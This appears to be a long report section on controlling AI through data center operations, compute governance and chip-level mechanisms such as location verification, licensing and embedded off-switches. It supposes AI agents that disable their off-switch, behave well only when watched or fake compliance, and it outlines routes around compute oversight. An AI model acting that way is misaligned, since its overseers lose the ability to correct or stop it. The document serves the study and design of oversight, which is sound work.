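From 2022 to 2024, Uptime asked operators whether they would trust AI to make operational decisions in a data center if it had been adequately trained on historical data. *Global Data Center Survey 2024* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share who said yes fell from 76% to 64% to 58%. Between 502 and 557 people answered each year, so the 18-point fall is too large to be sampling error. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and respondents in the later surveys may well have been thinking of a different kind of AI.

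Uptime's chief technology officer, Chris Brown, gives a similar explanation in FOSS Force's *Will Generative AI Be the Robot Running the Data Center?* (2024). He thought operators had seen generative AI get things "spectacularly wrong" and could imagine what one or two mistakes would do in a building where everything has to go right. He added that most people in the industry were uncomfortable with any kind of independent control, with or without AI.

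In 2025 Uptime replaced the yes/no question with a list (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, *Global Data Center Survey 2025*, 2025). Operators selected all the uses for which they would allow AI to make operational decisions, with the same assumption about training. There were 630 responses in 2025 and 613 in the newest survey, which ran in April and May 2026.

| Use of AI that operators would allow | 2025 | 2026 |
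|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Configuration changes | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

These figures can't extend the earlier series, but they help explain it. In 2025, only 6% of operators ruled out every use, while 35% would let AI control equipment, so an operator's answer to the old question probably depended on which use came to mind. The order of the uses is much more informative than the changes between 2025 and 2026, most of which are small enough to be chance.

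In 2026, fewer than a third of the operators surveyed would allow the kind of control that Google introduced in 2018. Donnellan and colleagues interpret that survey option as adjusting setpoints within ranges fixed in advance. But the printed option didn't include any ranges, and some operators who rejected it might accept control within strict limits. The survey also didn't specify the type of AI, so one respondent could have been judging a specialized cooling model and another a chatbot.

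### Why a cooling controller is easier to control than an agent

Google's system is highly controllable, in large part because of its task. The controller minimizes energy use, which can be metered, and operators can catch most serious mistakes with a thermometer. Someone who asks a general-purpose agent to free up space on a storage system also wants it to spare a colleague's only copy of some results, and many other things that nobody would think to mention. If experienced facility managers struggled to write down the limits for a cooling plant, probably nobody can write a complete list for such an agent.

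The controller can also do very little. None of its settings affects the operators' override, so it has no equivalent of the off-switch model's option to disable the switch. Nor could it work out that disabling the override would help, because the controller that Luo and colleagues built predicted energy use and 24 physical quantities, mostly about 15 minutes ahead, and nothing about people. A general-purpose agent with access to a command line can write new programs, change permissions and contact other machines. Nobody can list and filter all of those actions, and some may affect the safeguards. Engineers can confine the agent to fewer actions, but then it can do less useful work.

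A separate check is easy when the instruction is a number. The local system at a Google data center only had to compare each setpoint with its limits. Uptime Institute (2025) recommends something similar for language models, pairing them with fixed rules or a physics-based simulation that can veto a proposed action. This should work well for commands to pumps and chillers, but less well for an agent that writes software, since judging whether a long program is safe can take as much skill as writing it.

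The fallback may be the hardest part to reproduce with an agent. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017), which uses data center cooling as an example, explicitly assumes a known action that is very probably safe if the controller keeps applying it, and that eventually brings the plant back from routine unsafe states. Cooling operators also have some time to react because a server hall takes a while to overheat, although Donnellan and colleagues noted in 2024 that denser racks were shortening the delay. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database might do more damage than letting it finish, and switching it off does not recall a message it has sent or delete a copy it has made elsewhere. There may also be no older software that can take over its work.

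People could take over from an AI if enough of them are still there and know how, but even cooling may lose some of that protection. Smolaks lists the loss of staff skills among operators' common objections to AI, and Uptime Institute's *AI and cooling* (2025) describes cooling as leading a move toward "dark" facilities, which run without staff on site.

A language model is not necessarily harder to control than a neural network from 2018. If it can only propose setpoints, and a local system checks them, it is about as limited as Google's controller, and the risk comes from giving it wider access.

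### Reliability or alignment

Smolaks's list of common objections begins with "loss of control over automated functions", which sounds like the alignment researcher's concern. The others are about opaque decisions, accountability, data quality and security, staff skills, and AI that confidently gets things wrong. Someone could hold all of these objections without ever having imagined a system resisting its operators. The survey's ranking of uses mostly fits this reading, since operators are more willing to let AI analyze an alarm than reconfigure electrical equipment. Staffing is an exception, because only 24% would let AI handle it even though a bad shift schedule is unlikely to overheat a server. Some of the reluctance must therefore have other causes.

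Uptime also advises managers on reducing distrust. *Building trust* (Weinschenk, 2024) recommends choosing tools that display their estimated accuracy and explain their suggestions, and having respected team leaders demonstrate them. In the model of trust it uses, people hand over a decision, see a good result and perceive less risk the next time. That is reasonable for a cooling controller, which behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Good behavior is weaker evidence about an agent that can tell when it is being supervised, or one that only appears to comply, as some did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

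Operators' caution is best described as ordinary reliability practice, which led them to several of the safeguards that alignment researchers want. They have not adopted the alignment concern, and there is little sign that they started from it and reframed it. A survey could test this by asking operators how much control they would give an AI system that had made no mistakes in years of supervised use. Those worried only about reliability should be willing to give it more control, but those worried about alignment would first want to know why it had behaved so well. Donnellan and colleagues expect the answers to their own question to change considerably as operators gain experience with specialized tools.

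## Computing power as a point of control, and its reception in the trade press

Researchers in AI governance asked whether governments could control AI through the chips and electricity it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes their case most fully. Nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes released it that February, and none listed a chipmaker or data center company as an affiliation.

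They credit Tim Hwang as among the first to write about the importance of computing power for AI governance, in 2018. Yonadav Shavit had already proposed in 2023 that chips keep secure logs of their work, which a developer could later show to an inspector.

### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and governments have a poor record of preventing this. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips can't be downloaded, and two users can't use the same capacity at the same time.

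Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of large-scale compute:

- It is detectable. A cluster for training the largest models has tens of thousands of chips and draws up to dozens of megawatts. The building can cost billions of dollars, and its owner must get permits and an allocation of power.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, in the crudest case by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply.
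- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, which is much easier than measuring the talent of a research team.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs.

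Excludability matters most for loss of control, because it lets people cut off an AI system's computing power. Someone still has to notice that a chip is being misused. The paper suggests monitoring energy and compute use for signs of an intruder, but a model misusing chips that its developer had assigned to it might leave no such signs.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" sketches a dozen policies that could build on these properties. Some would help governments see what is happening, such as an international registry of AI chips or a duty on cloud companies to report very large customers. Others would change who gets computing power and when, for example by having a government buy up new chips and release them gradually to slow AI progress. The rest would enforce rules, in some cases through controls built into the chips, and the paper describes those as highly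 speculative. Its authors don't all favor every policy, and they warn that several could seriously harm privacy or concentrate too much power in governments.

The paper also compares AI training to uranium enrichment, which is also slow and expensive and which inspectors have monitored for decades. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is the equipment that does the processing. Enriched uranium also has far fewer uses than a capable model.

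### A training run that draws 45 megawatts

In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to notify the government before training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any known training run had used. Completing a run of that size in 90 days would take an average of about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster has to perform 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations every second. A chip of the Nvidia H100's generation can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it achieves 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴, the cluster needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and a little for cooling and networking, the cluster draws about 45 megawatts.

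Infrastructure engineers are among the first people outside an AI developer who could notice a large training run. Nobody can connect a 45-megawatt load without the electricity company knowing, and if the developer rents the chips, the cloud provider will bill it for 69 million chip-hours.

A satellite could show the size of a 45-megawatt data center, but not whether its chips were training a model or answering questions from a chatbot's users. An operator might be able to tell the two apart by the pattern of network traffic. Most large data centers contain general-purpose hardware rather than AI clusters, and 45 megawatts is not unusual for a data center. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 sites exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023.

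The numbers also depend on the developer's patience. Spread over a year, the same run takes fewer than 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts. And a regulator has to choose carefully what to count. The executive order had a separate rule for reporting clusters, with a threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data center. That is equivalent to about 100,000 of these chips, so the cluster in the example would fall well short of it, even though the training run would reach the limit for notification. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

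Cost is another obstacle to training such a model quietly. The paper says that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. This is an underestimate, because its footnote calculates the cost of a run the size of GPT-4's, which is one fifth as large. The same assumptions give about $520 million for 10²⁶ operations.

### Cheaper training, smaller hardware and scattered sites

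The most obvious threat to this scheme is technical progress, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, and a dollar buys more operations each year. If better algorithms alone halved the number of operations needed every year, after five years the developer in the example could train an equally capable model with 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts, which would not attract attention.

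Sastry and colleagues reply that the best models will still need the largest clusters. Leading developers also benefit from efficiency gains, and they will use the savings to build better models as long as more computing power keeps producing them. This is a good answer if the danger comes from frontier models, but a weaker one if it comes from a fixed level of ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. Sastry and colleagues accept this and recommend using the most powerful systems, while governments can still control them, to prepare defenses against what everyone else will be able to build later. On that view, compute governance mainly gives society more time to prepare. That time may be especially valuable for addressing loss of control, since the first system able to escape its developers would probably be a frontier one.

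Finished models are harder to find because, the paper suggests, running a single copy takes only a few dozen chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 36 chips draw about 50 kilowatts, equivalent to a few racks in a server room. Modifying a model can take even less hardware. With $200 and one GPU, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

The paper gives this as a reason to intervene earlier. If nobody can find every copy of a dangerous model, rules on its use will not be enough, and governments also need to oversee its development, when the hardware is conspicuous. But this doesn't help with models that take little computing power to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The executive order set its threshold for models trained on biological sequences at that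 level, a thousand times lower than the general one. By the arithmetic above, a 90-day run of 10²³ operations needs 32 chips and 45 kilowatts. A government could still require the developer to report such a run, but would be unlikely to detect it from outside. The paper says models like these need other policies.

A developer could also divide the work between sites. If it used 45 buildings with about 700 chips each, every building would draw one megawatt and none would stand out. This was difficult in 2024 because chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. The authors considered training across huge numbers of gaming GPUs technically infeasible, but they expected methods that need less communication to make it easier to split a run between data centers.

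Someone who scatters 32,000 chips across many buildings still has to buy or rent them from a handful of suppliers, so sales records could reveal what photographs of the buildings would miss. Where detectability fails, the argument therefore depends on the concentrated supply chain. But buyers whom the United States has cut off from its best chips have turned to smuggling, to unrestricted chips and to renting from cloud companies. The restrictions also give China a stronger reason to build a supply chain that nobody else controls. The paper describes this as extremely hard but not impossible. If China succeeded, a registry run by the current suppliers would cover only part of the world's chips.

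### Airstrikes in the data center press

Data center staff had encountered a harsher version of the idea a year before. On March 29, 2023, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on superintelligence whom IEEE's committee had quoted in 2016. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

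Data Center Dynamics (DCD) put the airstrike in its headline. The article itself was a straightforward report that called Yudkowsky a leading AI safety researcher and explained what alignment means. It quoted his main reason for urgency, that people who get a superhuman system wrong on the first attempt will not live to make a second, and included the condition about countries outside the agreement. DCD quoted no operator or equipment supplier in reply.

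People who run data centers could read an accurate account of the alignment problem in their own trade press, alongside a proposal to bomb some data centers. Yudkowsky had to explain himself over the next two days. He said he meant force under a treaty, as a last resort, and had not proposed a nuclear first strike. The DCD report shows that its editors thought the subject would interest their readers, but not whether any were persuaded.

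His plan accounts for cheaper training by lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve. If this continued for long enough, the limit would reach hardware that ordinary businesses own. Sastry and colleagues wanted to exempt such hardware, and their first recommended safeguard is to exclude small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI.

### How a registry became a kill switch

The 2024 paper reached the trade press through a University of Cambridge press release, *Artificial intelligence*. The release opened with the chip registry, followed by limits on how many chips can connect to each other and a "start switch" for training that several parties would have to operate together. Much further down, it mentioned disabling chips remotely in extreme circumstances. It called all the proposals exploratory.

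Verdict, a business technology site, followed the release closely and led with the case for regulating hardware. Several other sites put kill switches in their headlines instead. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* is typical. PC Gamer's headline began *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* and went on to mention Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Slashdot, a forum popular with programmers and system administrators, ran a long extract from The Register's report under the headline *Scientists Propose AI Apocalypse Kill Switches*.

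The Register's own account was more balanced than that headline. In the passages that Slashdot reproduced, it covered rules for cloud companies, export controls, the registry and the sharing of computing power for public benefit. It described kill switches as among the more extreme options and reported the authors' warnings that customers could lose privacy and that a veto over training might block useful AI.

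The paper proposes that a regulator could disable a chip, or slow it down, if its owner broke the rules or let a digital license lapse. "Kill switch" is a poor name for this. The paper uses the term when discussing risks, as an example of a remote mechanism that attackers might take over. In headlines, it meant a way for people to stop an AI system that had turned on them. HotHardware combined the two ideas, describing a switch with which regulators could check an AI's legitimacy and shut it down when it misbehaved. The actual proposal would stop a misbehaving model only if a regulator knew which chips it was running on. The paper also mentions the risk that a misaligned AI system might use the disabling mechanism against computing infrastructure.

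Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* kept kill switches out of its headline but made a different mistake. Most of the article summarizes the paper's chapter on the risks of compute governance, but presents them as risks of AI. For example, the paper warns that burdensome rules might slow the digital economy, while the article says that AI disrupts labor markets. The article then offers the registry and the kill switches as solutions, although the paper describes threats to privacy and the concentration of power as possible results of those policies. The only comment under the article ends with "Don't let them gimp consumer hardware," but the article doesn't mention that the paper proposes exempting consumer hardware. It also leaves out the many doubts the paper raises about its own proposals.

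Slashdot readers left about a hundred comments. Many were jokes, and there is no way to know how many commenters worked on infrastructure. Even so, the serious objections are the best record of how technically minded people reacted.

Several readers thought any switch was pointless because an intelligent system would find a way around it. One of them gave the self-preservation argument almost in full. Others thought the switch was unnecessary because anyone can cut the power to a computer.

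A reader called mysidia answered the second group, and probably understood the proposal better than the headline writers did. He wrote that the chips might be in another country, "so you aren't in control of the power". The purpose was to stop the owners of the hardware from using it as they liked. He therefore said the paper was describing digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films or running unlicensed software, and predicted that manufacturers would love an excuse to charge monthly fees for chips that customers had already bought. He was reframing a safety measure as a familiar commercial abuse and resisting it on that ground. Another reader compared the proposal to government backdoors in encryption, a comparison the chip industry later took up.

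In an exchange about emergency stops, one reader asked what was special about AI, since no credible engineer would design a safety-critical system without some means of overriding it. A reader who worked with industrial systems replied that cutting the power is often the wrong thing to do. Some chemical processes become most dangerous when they lose power, and a train's emergency button applies the brakes. He said engineers bring a machine into a safe state, and he doubted there is a general answer to what that state is for an AI. Emil Vlad had made much the same point about fail-safe design to IEEE six years earlier, using an aircraft as his example.

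### Moratoriums on construction

By 2026 proposals to stop building data centers, a much blunter way of limiting computing power, had become popular. Some supporters worry about losing control of AI, but most seem to have other reasons.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data center construction nationwide. Progressive Secretary's campaign page *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"* presents the pause as a chance to learn more about the buildings first. Sanders's own reasons are broader. In July, he said that the country should slow down to understand what AI will do to the economy, privacy and children's mental health, "and existential threats as well" (*'I wouldn't call it panic'*, Long and Webb, 2026). He listed those threats last then, but they were his ultimate concern in a Senate speech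 in early December, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). By then he was also asking for more direct measures than a construction pause, including laws to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

Some of his allies dislike this emphasis. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) defends him against critics on the left who call such warnings "criti-hype", meaning that the warnings exaggerate AI's power and so help to sell it.

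New York's pause has less to do with AI risk. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stopped new data centers for a year, the first such order by any state. Long and Webb attribute wider voter opposition to data centers to energy costs, water scarcity and a general unease with AI. The Republican alternative, voluntary pledges by technology companies to supply their own power, addresses electricity bills rather than loss of control over AI. By the time of Hochul's order, legislators in 15 states had proposed moratoriums, but bills reached the governor only in Maine and New York, and neither governor signed them.

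The midterm campaigns that autumn were also mostly about local costs. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), few voters found data center regulation on the ballot, but the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centers. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that Texas Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion. One organizer there said rural voters had noticed that the people closing their schools were giving billions to data centers. Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (2026) emphasizes water and heat, and ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) says the "energy-hungry behemoths" featured in television advertising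 worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Giella, 46 of the 47 local measures to restrict data centers that went to a vote passed.

The industry's own press treated the 2026 midterms as a story about opposition to the industry. DCD's *Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) identifies the winners by their opposition to data centers, and its summary credits Democratic gains to "AI data center opposition". Neither the headline nor the summary mentions AI safety. In 2023 the same publication had explained what alignment was when one researcher threatened data centers with airstrikes. The opposition in 2026 was a far more effective threat, and it came from people with little interest in alignment.

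Opinion polls don't settle how much the two concerns overlap. Giella cites one in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and another in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Many people must hold both views, but the risk may not be why they oppose data centers. A poll by the news site Heatmap offers better evidence because it let people explain in their own words why they opposed them. Very few gave a reason related to AI safety.

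### Whether the opposition makes AI safer

Andy Masley, a writer who has spent a year and a half disputing claims about data centers' environmental harm, starts from that poll. He is also very worried about advanced AI, and he thinks, without much confidence, that the backlash is neutral to somewhat harmful for safety.

Masley's main point is that blocking data centers locally barely slows AI progress, because a company that can't build in one county goes to the next. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state delays AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if none of the blocked data centers is built elsewhere. If all 15 states with proposed moratoriums passed them, and the delays added up, the total would be three to six days. Masley says that frontier training takes place on perhaps a dozen campuses and that, as far as he knew,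 local opposition had blocked none of them. The sites that do get blocked would mostly have run finished models for customers. The public would then have slower and more expensive AI, and less idea of what it can do, while the training runs that worry him continued.

He also sees political drawbacks. Voters may regard a politician who bans data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants to regulate the models, and may feel the problem has been dealt with. People who believe AI is a useless waste of water are also unlikely to take its dangers seriously. And if companies respond by spreading their computing across smaller buildings or moving it abroad, governments will find it harder to know where frontier training is happening. This last point follows from the case for compute governance, which works best when there are only a few enormous clusters.

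Masley concedes that he could be wrong if all this leads to a national moratorium combined with strict export controls, which might be a reasonable way to govern AI. Supporters can point to signs that it is heading there. Sanders told Long and Webb that people had dismissed a moratorium as a radical idea only months earlier, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since endorsed a federal one. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, said the precedent set in New York alarmed the industry because developers now had to assume the same could happen anywhere. That risk can discourage investment well beyond one state, and Narayanan's estimate doesn't include it. Companies also use many of the same chips for training and for serving customers, so a general shortage would make training more expensive too.

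There are good reasons to doubt that it will get that far. Most Democrats in Congress had not backed a national pause by July, and opponents in both parties argue that it would give China the lead. Even a national pause on construction would leave every existing data center running. A developer could do the 45-megawatt training run in an existing building by diverting 32,000 chips from serving customers for three months. To prevent that, a government would have to limit the training itself, as Sanders proposed in December, which would require the reporting and inspection that Sastry and colleagues described.

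## Controls built into AI chips

To limit training inside existing data centers, a government would need to know where the chips are and how much work each one is doing. AI governance researchers hoped to get this information, and perhaps some means of enforcement, from hardware-enabled mechanisms in the chips.

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered enforcement through chips highly speculative. Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use. Ansari, who works in computing and engineering at the University of Chester, used a four-point scale:

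- currently deployable: working versions exist
- near-term: the mechanism needs engineering work but no new research
- requires R&D: the idea is plausible but has no working prototype
- speculative: nobody has a clear way to build it

Ansari based the ratings on published papers rather than hardware tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. All the measures in the top category, such as billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection, leave the chip unchanged.

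### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is the mechanism closest to general use. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and records how long the reply takes.

If the round trip took time t, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 1 millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometers of the server. Light travels through optical fiber at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the limit drops to about 100 kilometers if the signal traveled only by fiber. A cautious verifier would use the 150-kilometer limit, since it can't be sure the whole route was fiber.

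A chip that replies quickly to a landmark server must be near it. Even a nearby chip's reply can be slow, though, because internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted location whenever the measurements can't rule that out.

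How fast a chip must reply depends on how far the landmark is from the place being ruled out. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. A reply that fast to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule it out, because the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometers away.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that verifying a chip's location with software alone was feasible and fairly cheap. This method would be much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It reports that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100 and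 that Nvidia is developing its own, starting with its Blackwell chips. A congressman who supports compulsory tracking says Nvidia privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Ansari rated the software version near-term in April 2026. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on December 1 that certain cloud providers outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia tool that verifies the identity and location of its products. When Nvidia first offered fleet monitoring, it was optional and relied on software that the operator installed and could remove. Making monitoring compulsory should help, because a chip that stops reporting would then be suspicious.

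Many chips already in service may never report their location. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says that current hardware lacks the mechanism, and that nobody can add it later to chips without certain firmware. The H100 prototype suggests that some recent chips have the necessary firmware, but chips without it will stay useful for years.

The method also works only once a chip is running and connected, so it can't detect a diversion during shipping. An attacker might find a faster network route, compromise a landmark or copy a chip's secret key. To address the last problem, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences from others of its kind instead of by a stored key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

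CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, concluded that the best system would combine these timing checks with a few physical inspections. A recent criminal case shows why inspections alone may not be enough. As Avellar and Grunewald recount, US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro shipped equipment to China illegally and showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. A dummy server with a copied sticker still can't sign a random number with the missing chip's key.

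Electrical engineers at Texas A&M University have studied how to make the timing tighter. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) note that a verifier has to set its deadline late enough for slow but honest replies. Each millisecond between the fastest honest reply and that deadline allows a chip to be about 100 kilometers farther away than it appears. In their simulation of an ordinary 5G network, the gap was 39 milliseconds, or about 3,900 kilometers. They propose putting a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU, so that the reply never passes through the server's own software, and using a low-delay form of 5G designed for uses such as remote surgery. This cut the simulated gap to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometers. The simulation used a single device on an idle network, whereas a real data center would have thousands of devices.

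They also found that their deadline rejects about one honest reply in a thousand. In the earlier example of a 32,000-chip cluster, that would mean about 32 false alarms each time the verifier checked every chip. A rule that permanently locked a chip after one late reply would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. The team instead gave each chip permission to compute for a short period, renewed each time the chip passes a check. An honest chip that fails a check then loses a little time, while repeated failures still alert the verifier.

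### Licenses and meters

Offline licensing applies much the same idea to chips without a network connection. A license is a signed digital message that lets a chip do a certain amount of computing. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into the license, a meter that records use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when its allowance runs out.

The chip stores the license issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, and uses it to check that licenses are genuine. Each license is for one chip, so the owner can't use it on another. It also includes a number that increases with each new license, and the chip rejects old numbers, so the owner can't use a license twice.

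Intel already does something similar through Intel On Demand, a program that sells customers licenses to unlock certain features of their processors. In 2024, a Slashdot reader predicted that manufacturers would charge fees for chips people had already bought, which is close to what Intel's program does. In the governance version that RAND proposed the same year, a GPU with an expired license would fall to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari.

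The issuer has to decide how much computing each license should allow. If one license covered one chip for one day, a 90-day training run on 32,000 chips would need 2.9 million licenses. Longer licenses would reduce administration but let a stolen chip keep working for longer.

Ansari thinks licensing is feasible in the near term if it builds on the security features of existing chips. A version that could withstand a government with physical access to the hardware requires R&D. Either way, a license shows only that its issuer agreed to a certain amount of computing on a particular chip, so identical licenses could be used to run a climate simulation or to train a dangerous model.

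Licensing depends on metering, which even without licensing could help a regulator check whether a training run had exceeded a legal threshold. A meter could measure arithmetic operations, clock cycles, data transfers or energy use. The H100 already has counters for several of these, but Ansari considers them weak protection against a dishonest owner because they are meant for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one.

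Even a perfect meter would not reveal which model a chip had been working on. To add up the computation in a training run, a regulator needs readings from every chip used, and a dishonest developer could leave some out. Software can help by recognizing training from its pattern of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against people who disguise their work.

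### Off-switches inside the chip

A single meter and throttle also give an attacker a single target. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of tiny "security blocks" across each chip. Each block does a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data, and works only while it is authorized.

When the chip powers on, each block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorizes the chip's use. The authorizer signs a license for that number and returns it. The block then checks the signature and raises its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

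The authorizer therefore never sends an "off" signal. Petrie chose this arrangement, known as a dead man's switch, because such a signal might not reach a stolen chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

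Ansari rates embedded off-switches as requiring R&D and doubts that their circuit blocks could stay so small, because protecting them against physical attacks takes extra circuitry. Nobody has reported building such an off-switch. Chip companies would have to include the blocks in future chips, which would then take years to replace today's.

The design would also worry data center operators. If the authorizer lost its signing keys, every chip that depended on them would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups of the keys in several places and issuing licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. But long licenses don't help after a power failure, because each chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts. Operators would have to wait for new licenses before the chips could do any work.

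Long licenses also make the switch a poor emergency stop, though it is much better suited to disabling stolen chips. If the authorizer refused to renew a license because an AI system was misbehaving, the chips would keep running until the allowance ran out, possibly days later.

### A guarantee processor for every chip

The most ambitious proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or flexHEG, which would let people change the rules on a chip after it leaves the factory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this "guarantee processor", which can encrypt it, sign a record of it or block it. If someone tries to break in, the device erases its secret keys and could also ruin the chip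 by blowing microscopic fuses.

The signed records, or receipts, let a developer prove something about a model without revealing the details. If three devices contribute 2, 3 and 4 units of computing to a model, they can combine their receipts into one that proves the total was below 10. A developer could also use receipts to prove that it had not done something. For example, if a data center's chips can perform 100 units of work in a month and the receipts for permitted work add up to 100, the chips had no capacity left for a secret training run.

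The chip's owner could use all this only to prove compliance. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model beyond a certain size. Several governments might have to approve any change to those rules, and the chip could stop working if its owner failed to install an update about every three months.

Supporters originally hoped that flexHEG would protect privacy almost completely. According to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, chips would check compliance themselves, making chip registries, location tracking and human inspectors unnecessary. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought this probably wasn't feasible, because nobody could trust the first versions enough to do without occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a list of where the devices were.

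The memo shows that the design was still at an early stage. For permanently disabling a chip, it suggested nanothermite, a powder that burns at a very high temperature, perhaps with a circuit that would ignite it automatically when the power failed. Data center operators would probably object to that. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month, gave the fuses as its example instead.

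The memo also predicted that a coordinated effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. According to the interim report, a proof of concept was already under way, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $5,000 per unit, though it wasn't meant to be fully secure. In April 2026 Ansari still rated flexHEG as requiring R&D. One unanswered question was how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor. Cooling is also difficult because AI chips get very hot, and an enclosure that keeps people out must still let the heat escape.

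Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. For companies and criminal groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A government with a specialized laboratory could probably break into individual chips, but doing so thousands of times would be impractical, and inspectors might find traces. A flaw that someone secretly introduced during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

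### From policy reports to hardware research

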